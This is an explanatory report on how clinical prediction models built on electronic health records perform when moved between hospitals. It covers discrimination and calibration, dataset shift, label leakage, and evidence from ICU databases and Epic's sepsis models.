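# How clinical prediction models built on health records perform at other hospitals, and whether differences between patient populations predict the loss

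## What does it mean for a clinical model to work at another hospital?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome from data about them. Common outcomes are death in hospital, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). Many newer models take their inputs from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital record of each patient's diagnoses, measurements, drugs and procedures. Nearly 96% of US hospitals had an EHR system by 2015, according to *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024).

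Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* that most developers work with the records of a single hospital. This is called the source hospital, and the hospital where doctors later want to use the model is called the target hospital. The target's patients, equipment and record-keeping may differ from the source's, so a model that does well at the source may do worse at the target.

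### From a record to a predicted risk

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, built models that use data from a patient's first 24 hours in an intensive care unit (ICU) to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. The inputs, or covariates, come from SAPS II, an established severity score, and consist of 12 physiological measurements (vital signs and laboratory values), the patient's age, and whether the stay was for planned surgery. ICU staff take many of these measurements repeatedly, so the researchers kept the worst value of each, such as the lowest Glasgow Coma Score, a scale of consciousness. They replaced missing values with the average, then rescaled every covariate so that 0 is the average in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

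A logistic regression turns these 14 numbers into a risk p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ is −3, each standard deviation above the average age adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and each standard deviation below the average coma score adds 0.6. A patient who is average on every predictor then has a 4.7% risk of death. A patient one standard deviation older than average, with a coma score two standard deviations below average, has log-odds of −3 + 0.5 + 1.2 = −1.3, which is a risk of 21%.

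Training means searching for coefficients b that make the recorded deaths and survivals as probable as possible, with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty limits overfitting, which is the fitting of chance patterns that will not recur in new patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues used neural networks, which replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function but still output a probability for each patient.

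### Ranking patients and stating risks

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) covers 32 ways to score a clinical prediction model. Comparisons between hospitals rely mostly on two properties, discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is a model's ability to separate patients who will have the outcome from those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also known as the c-statistic. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model predicted risks of death of 40% and 15% for two patients who died, and 20%, 10% and 5% for three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives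 six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, all except the 15% and 20% pair, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Now halve all five risks. The order of the patients does not change, and neither does the AUROC, but at least one of the two sets of risks must be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should die. The crudest check compares the average predicted risk with the overall death rate. A finer one is the calibration slope, the b in

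log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds that the model predicted)

The ideal calibration slope is 1. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% die 75% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% die 25% of the time.

In practice, models often rank patients by risk well but estimate the risks themselves poorly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed across about 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. By the end of that period, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died.

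A model can also predict the right average risk but be wrong for patients at high risk. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, on 38,642 others. The AUROC was 0.81, and the number of deaths matched the prediction to within about 1%. The calibration slope was 0.72, because the model overstated the risk of patients it placed above 20%. Riley and colleagues doubt that this would affect treatment much, since a doctor would probably treat a high-risk and a very-high-risk patient alike. The predictions were good at risks of around 5% to 10%, where treatment decisions would change.

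Some models misestimate risk around the threshold used to decide treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, whose AUROCs were almost identical (0.771 and 0.776). QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

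### Internal and external validation

A model's score on the patients it was trained on overstates how well it will perform on new ones, especially when the training patients are few. Developers therefore set some patients aside for testing, or refit the model many times, leaving out a different group each time. This is called internal validation because the test patients come from the source hospital's own population. External validation applies the finished model, without refitting, to patients from another time or place. Riley and colleagues stress that the point is to test the model as its developers specified it.

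For each of ten hospitals, Singh and colleagues trained a model on 90% of a sample of 1,631 stays, tested it on the remaining 10%, and then tested it at the other nine hospitals. The generalisation gap is the model's result at the new (target) hospital minus its result at the original (source) hospital, so a negative gap in AUROC means the model did worse at the target. The median AUROC gap across hospital pairs was small, at −0.018, but the gap varied widely between pairs.

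The home hospital's figure in that subtraction is less certain than it looks. Ten per cent of 1,631 stays is 163 patients. At death rates of 3.9% to 9.3%, the range for the middle half of hospitals in the study, that group would include about 6 to 15 deaths. A common rule of thumb for external validation is to have at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. Singh and colleagues averaged over 100 random subsamples, which makes the figure more stable but doesn't increase the number of deaths in a hospital's data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) advise against single random splits for a similar reason, because a small dataset leaves too few patients both for building the model and for testing it. They prefer resampling methods, which use every patient for both.

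The generalisation gap is also a weak definition of "working" because it doesn't show how well a model could do at the new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on records from many US hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.749, and tested it at a Boston hospital, where its AUROC was 0.769. Judged by the gap, the model had improved. But a model trained on the Boston hospital's own data reached 0.824, so the imported model was well short of what was possible. Its score rose because the Boston patients were easier to rank by risk. AUROC depends on case mix, the composition of a hospital's patients by age, illness and severity, so a fair assessment compares the imported model with a locally trained one as well as with its own score at home.

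There is no accepted threshold for deciding whether a model works. Collins and colleagues call the judgement subjective and object to the word "validated", which sounds like a seal of approval. A successful external validation is evidence that the model worked at one hospital during one period.

### Why intensive care, and which databases

Most of the evidence on moving EHR models comes from intensive care. The patients need close monitoring, so their records are dense. Death is common enough to study, and a warning can change treatment within hours. Access to data probably counts for as much as any of this. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, note that critical care is unusual in having several public databases. When Sauer, Dam and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU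 Data Sets*, searched for those covering adults, they found four:

- eICU holds 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew it from a remote-monitoring service that the company Philips runs for intensive care units.
- MIMIC-IV comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current version has 94,458 ICU stays from 2008 to 2022; many published comparisons used earlier versions that ended in 2019.
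- HiRID comes from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland and covers almost 34,000 admissions from 2008 to 2016. Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, describe its distinctive feature, an entry every two minutes for most bedside measurements.
- AmsterdamUMCdb, or AUMCdb, comes from a university hospital in the Netherlands, and the version behind most studies has 23,106 admissions from 2003 to 2016. Elbers (2026), in *AmsterdamUMCdb*, presents an enlarged version with 78,000 admissions up to 2023.

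Elbers also lists newer databases from Austria, Brazil and South Korea, but few published studies use them yet. The four older databases all cover hospitals in rich Western countries, and some of their data are getting old. Researchers still build new models on eICU admissions from 2014–2015, as in *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke seizures*.

### How two hospitals can differ

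Write x for a patient's covariates and y for the outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two at a hospital, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes the hospital's mix of patients. P(y|x), which a prediction model estimates, is a patient's risk given their covariates.

Under covariate shift, P(x) differs between the hospitals and P(y|x) stays the same. Among stays with a known admission type, surgical patients make up 72% in AUMCdb and 19% in eICU. If a 70-year-old surgical patient with a given set of laboratory values had the same risk in both places, that difference in admissions would be pure covariate shift.

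Concept shift is a difference in P(y|x) between hospitals, meaning that patients with the same covariates have different risks. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose sepsis protocol prescribes a fixed set of tests whenever a doctor suspects infection. A model trained there can score well by treating the presence of those tests as a sign of sepsis. At a hospital that orders the same tests for nearly everyone, a patient with an identical record has a much lower risk. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the fact that every EHR entry reflects somebody's decision to measure something. Those decisions vary with training, policy and insurance incentives.

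The third change is in prevalence, the overall frequency P(y) of the outcome. Rockenschaub and colleagues harmonised the four databases and found these rates:

| Database | Death in the ICU | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| HiRID | 8.2% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| eICU | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |

In the textbook case of a prevalence change, the patients who die have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, as do the survivors, and only the death rate differs. Bayes' rule then multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same constant. Going from eICU's death rate to AUMCdb's, that constant is about 3.2, so a patient with a 10% risk in eICU would have a 26% risk in AUMCdb. A model calibrated on eICU would therefore underestimate the risk of every patient in AUMCdb. Its AUROC would not change, because AUROC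 compares a random patient who died with a random survivor and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

Moving a model between real hospitals usually involves all three kinds of difference. Amsterdam has the highest death rate in the table but the lowest rates of kidney injury and sepsis, which would be surprising if its patients were simply sicker overall. Treatment also differs. Sauer and colleagues report mechanical ventilation in 83% of AUMCdb patients and 21% of eICU patients. Definitions affect the rates too. The ICU death rate is 9.9% across all AUMCdb admissions but 15.8% in the table, because the mortality task covers only the stays eligible for a prediction after 24 hours, about half of the total. Rockenschaub and colleagues leave open whether the variation in outcome rates reflects the patients, the quality of the data, or both.

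A target hospital can compare its P(x) with the source hospital's as soon as it has patient records, using measures such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to quantify the difference. To compare P(y|x), it also needs to know the patients' outcomes.

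## How much accuracy do models lose at a new hospital?

The broadest estimate comes from intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies that applied machine learning to routine records to predict death, sepsis, kidney injury or other deterioration up to a week ahead. Only 84 of them tested the model at a hospital that contributed no training data. AUROC was lower at the new hospital by 0.037 on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). This means that when comparing a patient who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the models ranked about four fewer in every 100 pairs correctly.

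Individual changes in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140, far more variation than chance would produce. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, so the median loss must have been close to 0.05. The pooled mean loss was somewhat smaller, probably because the reviewers' statistical model gave less weight to extreme results and imprecise studies.

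A loss of 0.037 matters more for a model that starts with lower accuracy. A model that starts at 0.85 loses about a tenth of its advantage over chance, while one that starts at 0.65 loses a quarter.

Some of the average loss may come from how the reviewers selected results. When a study compared several algorithms, they recorded the one that performed best at the original hospital. This favours algorithms that scored well partly by chance, and their scores would tend to fall on new patients even at the same hospital. The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 84 validated studies, 83% used data from MIMIC or eICU, and 43% used no other data. The average therefore mostly describes moves between American hospitals.

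### Ten hospitals on equal terms

Published studies differ in their covariates, algorithms and sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in accuracy loss comes from the hospitals. Singh and colleagues held all of these constant across ten eICU hospitals. When a model was moved to another hospital, the median change in AUROC was only −0.018, but a quarter of the models' moves lost more than 0.065 and another quarter gained more than 0.032. Part of that spread is chance, because the test groups at the models' original hospitals contained few deaths.

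Models from the largest hospital had a much worse median gap, −0.087. This may be more because their AUROCs were unusually high on that hospital's own patients than because they performed poorly elsewhere. Across all pairs, half of the AUROCs at target hospitals were between 0.778 and 0.832. If these models had AUROCs in the same range at other hospitals, their AUROCs at the largest hospital would have been roughly 0.87 to 0.92.

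Calibration was worse, with a median slope of 0.853 at the target hospitals (interquartile range 0.725 to 0.983). Most models had slopes below 1, which means their predictions were too extreme. The median change in slope from the original hospital to the target was −0.074, which suggests that slopes were already around 0.93 at the original hospitals and that about half of the shortfall from 1 existed before the models were moved.

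Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups of patients. Singh and colleagues classed patients as high-risk if their predicted risk exceeded the target hospital's death rate. They then compared the false negative rate, the share of deaths that occurred among patients classed as low-risk, between African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, and everyone else. The two rates typically differed by about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the differences ran from 4.6 to 16.8 points. The rate was higher for the minority group in some transfers and for the majority in others. These differences did not track the overall AUROC or calibration slope, so a hospital could not have detected them from those measures.

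The groups were small, however, and one hospital had only 74 minority patients. At the death rates typical of these hospitals, three to seven of them would have died, so one more missed death would change the false negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. The researchers also took the absolute size of each difference, so the median would be above zero even if the models worked equally well for both groups.

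When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four US regions and moved models between regions, the losses nearly disappeared. The median AUROC gap was −0.001, and the middle half of gaps ran from −0.017 to +0.016. The median calibration slope rose to 0.968, and the typical difference in false negative rates between patient groups fell to 4 percentage points. The variety of hospitals in the training data may have helped, but the regional samples were also three times as large (5,000 stays against 1,631), and the experiment can't separate the two effects. More data reduces overfitting, which brings the slope closer to 1, and larger test groups reduce chance differences in false negative rates.

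### Between Dresden and Boston

Models can lose more accuracy when they are moved between countries. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, moved models in both directions between MIMIC-IV and a university hospital in Dresden, Germany. The German data cover 25,062 patients in surgical and anaesthetic intensive care. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 28 routine measurements and calculated each model's "model-specific generalisability loss", their term for the generalisation gap in AUROC. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in AUROC among the six models.

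| Outcome | Dresden to Boston | Boston to Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 0.065–0.115 | 0.061–0.102 |
| ICU stay of 7 days or more | 0.008–0.089 | 0.150–0.201 |
| Return to the ICU within 72 hours | 0.012–0.096 | 0.043–0.092 |

Every mortality model lost more than the meta-analysis average of 0.037. The worst results were for length of stay. A boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.784 in Boston and about 0.58 in Dresden, where the best locally trained model reached 0.737. Logistic regression lost almost nothing when moved from Dresden to Boston. Death is the same event in both countries, but length of stay also depends on when a hospital chooses to move patients out, and Bohlen and colleagues suspect a fundamental difference in that practice. The meta-analysis found no difference in average loss between models of death and models of other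 outcomes, but it combined many different outcomes in the second group.

The loss also varied by type of model. Logistic regression usually lost the least accuracy, and neural networks and boosted trees the most. But a small loss doesn't necessarily make a model a good choice, because a model that performs poorly at its original hospital has little accuracy to lose. Bohlen and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the "comparative generalisability loss", which is a model's AUROC at the target hospital minus the best AUROC that any imported model achieved there. By this measure, the best mortality model in both directions of transfer was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate risk curve for each covariate and sums them. Logistic regression was best for length of stay. The complex models did not rank first for any outcome. Because the study covered only two hospitals,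 it is unclear how far these rankings would hold elsewhere.

### Why calibration suffers more than ranking

Some differences between hospitals, such as a uniform shift in the odds of death, make every predicted risk wrong without changing the order of patients by risk.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) reported an early test on eICU in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*. They trained a single logistic regression on half of 46 hospitals and tested it at each of the others. Cross-validation within the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854 and a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. At the other hospitals the ratio ranged from 0.56, where the model predicted nearly 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred, to 1.43, where 43% more patients died than it predicted.

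AUROC also varied, from 0.688 to 0.933, with no consistent decline. Chance accounts for part of both ranges, because some hospitals contributed little more than 500 stays. With 30 deaths among 500 patients, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

Overfitting also worsens calibration. An overfitted model tends to have coefficients that are too large. If they are all too large by the same factor, the calibration slope falls below 1, but the model still ranks patients in the same order. A hospital can correct this kind of error, or a uniform shift in risk, by rescaling the predictions.

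Ranking and calibration can also fail together. Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, used MIMIC-IV to find short formulas that combine a few laboratory results into a risk score. Their mortality score is

blood urea nitrogen × glucose × (red cell distribution width)² / albumin²

where red cell distribution width measures how much red blood cells vary in size. The researchers fixed this formula, a similar one for sepsis, and the conversion from score to risk, and then tested them on eICU. AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.698 for mortality and from 0.781 to 0.708 for sepsis. The calibration slopes, which had been 1.05 and 0.98 on MIMIC-IV, fell to 0.69 and 0.70. At a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 2% would die about 6% of the time.

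A rough calculation suggests that these slopes mostly reflect the loss of ranking ability. Assume that the predicted log-odds follow normal distributions with the same spread in patients with and without the outcome, and at both hospitals. Then

slope at target / slope at source = Φ⁻¹(AUROC at target) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC at source)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For mortality, the predicted slope at the target is 1.05 × 0.519/0.749, or 0.73, against the 0.69 observed. For sepsis, it is 0.98 × 0.548/0.776, or 0.69, against 0.70. The AUROCs and slopes come from slightly different sets of patients, so the close match is partly luck, but the logic is general. When covariates reveal less about who will die, predictions should move closer to the average risk. An imported model keeps spreading them as widely as before.

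### Why some models improve

Meirman and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They derived a new mortality formula from eICU, where its AUROC was 0.729, and tested it on MIMIC-IV, where its AUROC was 0.771. Together, the two experiments give four results:

| | Tested on MIMIC-IV | Tested on eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from MIMIC-IV | 0.773 | 0.698 |
| Formula from eICU | 0.771 | 0.729 |

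By the generalisation gap, the formula developed on MIMIC-IV lost 0.075 when moved to eICU, and the one developed on eICU gained 0.042 when moved to MIMIC-IV. But when the two formulas are compared in the same database, the imported one did about as well as the local one on MIMIC-IV and worse by 0.031 on eICU. Most of the apparent loss and all of the apparent gain arose because both formulas ranked MIMIC-IV patients more accurately, probably because of case mix. The MIMIC-IV data in this study cover all kinds of hospital admission, including many patients who never needed intensive care, whereas the eICU data cover intensive care only. It is easier to tell a dying patient from someone with a minor illness than from another patient in intensive care. The comparison is approximate because each of the four results comes from its own set of patients with complete laboratory data.

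A model's AUROC can also vary between hospitals within a single database. Meirman and colleagues calculated the MIMIC-IV formula's AUROC separately at 112 eICU hospitals with enough deaths to estimate it. The median was 0.703, and the middle half of hospitals ranged from 0.674 to 0.725. They estimated that 55% of the variation in AUROC reflected real differences between hospitals and the rest was chance. A model developed at a hospital whose patients are hard to rank by risk will therefore often appear to improve when it is tested elsewhere.

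### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known loss of accuracy outside the research databases is that of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies EHR software to a large share of US hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At one alert threshold, the model flagged a third of the hospitalisations with sepsis, and only 12% of all the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis.

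However, Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in the definition of sepsis.

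The Michigan result falls near the middle of a wide range found in later tests. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies covering 11 sites and over 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, and both extremes came from one network of nine hospitals. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs also had the highest rates of sepsis, at about 12%. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several conditions.

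Some of Epic's other models lost less accuracy. Its deterioration index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 at other hospitals, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported. The readmission model had a pooled AUROC of 0.70, compared with Epic's 0.73. The end-of-life index dropped from 0.89 to 0.76, but two of the three studies that Patel and colleagues pooled for it covered only cancer patients.

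In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, built from boosted trees, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. The second version did better at every site. All four systems had fine-tuned it before using it, so the study didn't test how well it works without local training.

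Even after fine-tuning, hospitals needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model's true accuracy may be somewhat lower than reported, because its alerts were live and could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

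All these numbers depend heavily on which patients a study includes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher largely because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. A study that includes such visits will report a higher AUROC than a study of admitted patients, even with the same model.

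Measured accuracy also depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The gap between the lowest and highest is more than twice the average loss in the meta-analysis, even though the hospital didn't change.

How a study counts predictions can also change the measured accuracy. Epic's model produces a score every 15 minutes. The second version's AUROC in Michigan was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each encounter once, but 0.72 when they judged every score separately by whether sepsis followed during that hospital stay.

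### Models pretrained on millions of records

A foundation model for health records learns general patterns from a very large collection of patient histories, and developers then adapt it to particular predictions. Its main component, the encoder, turns a patient's history into a list of numbers. A further layer, trained on patients whose outcomes are known, turns those numbers into a risk. A hospital could import both the encoder and this layer, which would be direct transfer, or import the encoder and train its own layer.

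Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, took the second route across a large distance. Zhang pretrained encoders on insurance records of 3.99 million patients in Taiwan, translated between the Taiwanese and American medical codes, and adapted the encoders to MIMIC-IV using outcomes from the Boston hospital. Each encoder was specific to one outcome, so they were narrower than a general-purpose foundation model. For comparison, Zhang trained the same architecture without any pretraining, and with pretraining on the Boston records themselves. The AUROCs on held-out Boston patients were:

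| Outcome | No pretraining | Pretrained in Taiwan | Pretrained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Hospital stay of 7 days or more | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.855 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.637 |

Models pretrained in Taiwan had an AUROC 0.004 to 0.022 lower than models pretrained in Boston, and gained about two-thirds to three-quarters as much from pretraining. These losses are smaller than most of those between Dresden and Boston, but Bohlen and colleagues used their models at the new hospital unchanged, whereas Zhang's were first adapted using training data from 80% of the Boston patients. Zhang's figures therefore show how much of what the encoder learned in Taiwan remains useful in Boston, and a hospital with no outcome data of its own should not expect losses this small.

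## Why do models lose accuracy when they move?

A model's formula stays the same when it moves, so any change in its accuracy must come from the data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, attribute every such loss to a difference between the joint distributions of the training data and the new site's data. They divide the sources of this difference into "experimental" and "inherent". Developers can control experimental sources, such as overfitting, information leaks and mismatched definitions. Inherent sources, such as local testing habits, arise from how hospitals generate clinical data and remain even after careful development. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures which group causes more of the loss, but they argue that inherent sources cause many of the failures.

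The problem is much older than electronic health records. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on patients from elsewhere. Twenty years later Tim de Dombal doubted that one hospital's data could ever support a diagnostic program for others, because surveys had shown that diseases vary in frequency and presentation from place to place.

Some causes leave a large trace in the covariates, so a hospital could detect them before it has outcomes. Others leave none.

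### Mistakes in development

Testing a model on held-out patients exposes most overfitting before the model moves, but some of these tests are flawed. The developers of CheXNet, which detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, first divided their data by image instead of by patient, so the same patients could appear in both the training set and the test set. Lasko and colleagues report that the model still failed at other hospitals after the developers corrected this mistake, so the faulty split explains at most part of the failure. Comparing covariates between hospitals does not reveal overfitting, because it occurs even when two hospitals have identical mixes of patients.

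An information leak gives the model data in training that it will not have when doctors use it. Suppose developers cut the records of sepsis patients at the onset of sepsis but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then reveal that a patient never developed sepsis.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well a model can predict from leaked information alone. They predicted death in hospital in MIMIC-IV using only diagnosis codes, which coders finalise after discharge, and reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The researchers then reviewed 100 highly cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the same admission, 37 used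 that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs. Testing such a model on another hospital's archived records may not reveal the leak, because those records also contain final codes. The model loses this accuracy when it runs on current patients, whose codes do not exist yet.

Changing the definition of an outcome changes which predictions count as correct. This partly explains the Epic sepsis model's poor result in Michigan. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 2.9% of encounters by one standard definition and in 1.2% of the same encounters by another. The model's AUROC was highest for the second definition, perhaps because the model uses vital signs as inputs and that definition relies on signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate.

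In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the evaluation method made an even larger difference than it had in Michigan. Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 with every score judged separately. A hospital that compared its own per-score result with a published per-patient result would see a large loss caused by the evaluation method rather than by its patients.

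Lasko and colleagues also describe a 1997 model that estimated a pneumonia patient's chance of surviving with usual hospital care. Its developers wanted to use it to decide who could safely stay at home, but that is a different question. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. At home, without that care, their risk would be higher. A similar error could arise between two hospitals if only one of them treated asthma patients so aggressively. Patients with the same covariates would then have different risks at the two hospitals, and comparing covariates would not reveal this.

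### Different patients and different rates of disease

Case mix may explain part of the variation in the AUROC of Epic's second sepsis model. Wong and colleagues studied the model at four health systems. At the two that each consisted of a single specialist referral centre, the AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.85, and 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. At the other two, the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.92, and 72% and 60% of cases began there. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is more complex and harder to predict. However, four systems are too few to isolate the effect of case mix, especially as each had fine-tuned its own copy of the model.

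Dutta and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used one model in one health system. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, AUROC was 0.90 for scores from the emergency department, 0.82 for those from the wards and 0.76 for those from intensive care. Most patients in intensive care have abnormal measurements, so an abnormal value is weaker evidence of sepsis there. In the work Malcom describes, researchers suspect that the first version performed poorly at hospitals with sicker patients for the same reason.

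*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may overstate the difference.

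Case mix shows up in the covariates as long as the hospital records whatever differs, such as age, admission type or ward. A difference in the overall rate of the outcome is much harder to see. Let π be the death rate. The covariate distribution is then a mixture of two groups:

P(x) = π P(x | died) + (1 − π) P(x | survived)

If only the death rate π changes, a covariate's average changes by the difference in π times the difference between its averages in patients who die and patients who survive. Suppose a covariate averages one standard deviation higher in patients who die. Going from eICU's death rate of 5.5% to AUMCdb's 15.8% would raise its overall average by only 0.10 standard deviations, but the odds of death for patients with the same covariates would more than triple.

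Whatever causes a real change in prevalence usually changes other things too. Lasko and colleagues point out that the causes of a disease, such as diet, genetics and exposure to drugs, vary in frequency between places. Comparing patient populations on the model's covariates will reveal this difference if the covariates include those causes, but hospital records often omit them. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) gives the example of a model of coronary heart disease that overestimates risk by substantially different amounts in different settings.

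### Different instruments and units

Lasko and colleagues cite a model that used three-dimensional retinal scans to identify patients who needed a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans from the type of scanner used for its training data and 46% on scans from another type. The developers retrained only the part of the model that turns a raw scan into a map of tissue layers, and the error rate on the second type fell to 3%. They left the part that recognises disease unchanged, so the change of scanner must have caused nearly all of the errors.

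Laboratory values can go wrong in the same way. American laboratories usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and European ones in micromoles per litre, which makes the European number 88 times as large. A model that expected the American unit but received the European one would treat healthy kidneys as failing. Comparing the two hospitals' creatinine values would reveal an error of that size.

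A small bias is more troublesome. If one laboratory's method gives creatinine readings that are 10% too high, the hospital's patients will appear to have slightly worse kidney function than those at the source hospital. Patients whose kidney function really was slightly worse could produce exactly the same distribution. The model's predictions would be too high if the readings were biased but might be right if the difference were real, and no one could tell which was true from the covariates alone.

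### Different decisions about whom to test

Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

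The hour at which a test is ordered also predicts death, in some cases better than the result does, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024). Hospitals collect most routine blood samples in the early morning, so a test at another hour suggests that staff were worried about the patient.

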